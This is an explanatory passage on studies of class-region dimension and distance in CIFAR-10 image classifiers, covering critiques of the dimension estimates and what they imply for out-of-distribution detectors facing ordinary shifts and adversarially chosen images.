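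Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when someone can change each pixel value by up to about eight grey levels out of 255. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional class regions, and random images lay farther from them. In the most robust networks, the average participation ratio was about 250, still far above the 10 for natural images. A few of their classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and samples from these were recognisable as deer, dogs and horses.

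None of these networks was designed to have low-dimensional class regions, which makes the correlation more interesting. The correlation does not establish that low dimension causes robustness, since the networks also differ in training data, size and method.

### What the dimension estimates measure

The estimates depend heavily on where the sampling starts. Random noise images already have a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a tiny alteration, the altered images keep almost all of that variation, whatever the shape of the region they enter. A published critique reports that starting from single-colour images gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a two-neighbour estimate of about 13. The results show that both methods partly measure the starting images, so neither these figures nor 3,060 gives the true dimension.

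This also weakens the evidence that distance depends on dimension. Samples that stay close to the noise keep its high dimension, while those that move farther away can lose it, so distance and dimension would be somewhat correlated even if a region's dimension had no influence on its distance.

The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because the network's set contains everything it would accept, while the natural set contains only photographs from a collection. People would still recognise a cat under a light layer of noise, and noise can vary in all 3,072 directions, so the set of images people would accept as cats also has full dimension, strictly speaking. It differs from the network's set in how far an image can change in each direction before it stops counting as a cat.

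Dimension is also a poor guide to volume. For example, the set of all 32 by 32 colour images whose first value lies within a millionth of 0.5 has 3,072 dimensions but fills only two millionths of pixel space. Every image is within a distance of 0.5 of this set, because only one value has to change. Random images, by comparison, are about 22.6 apart. A class region can therefore be close to every image while filling little of pixel space. The ten CIFAR-10 regions cannot each fill most of the space, because a network cannot give two classes a probability above 0.9 for the same image.

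The measured distances are less vulnerable to these objections because they don't depend on an estimate of dimension or volume. After a small alteration to random noise, an ordinary network confidently assigned it to a chosen class. Natural images of other classes needed a slightly smaller alteration.

### Ordinary shifts and chosen inputs

A camera pointed at a street will practically never produce one of the noise-like images in these regions. When the unfamiliar inputs are real pictures, such as new animals, house numbers or another hospital's scans, a detector's performance depends on where its encoder places them, and good encoders usually place them far from the familiar ones. The developer still has to check that the encoder responds to the expected kind of change, since DINOv2, for example, is a good choice for detecting new kinds of animal but a poor one for detecting a dirty lens.

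A miss rate of 5 percent is an average over pictures that were not chosen to fool the detector. An anonymous user of an online service may be trying to fool it, and such a user needs only one picture that the detector accepts. Regions that ordinary data never reach then matter, however little probability they contain.

Salvatore and colleagues measured confidence and similarity to text, so their distances do not carry over directly to Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores. An image with typical features has to satisfy hundreds of conditions, rather than just the one on class probability, so the region a feature-based detector accepts should be smaller and perhaps farther away. More robust encoders might push it farther still, but the 18-network comparison included only classifiers. Adding a pixel-space detector such as LMD would catch some changes that the features discard, though results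 on ordinary datasets do not measure how well the pair would withstand an attacker who knew about both.
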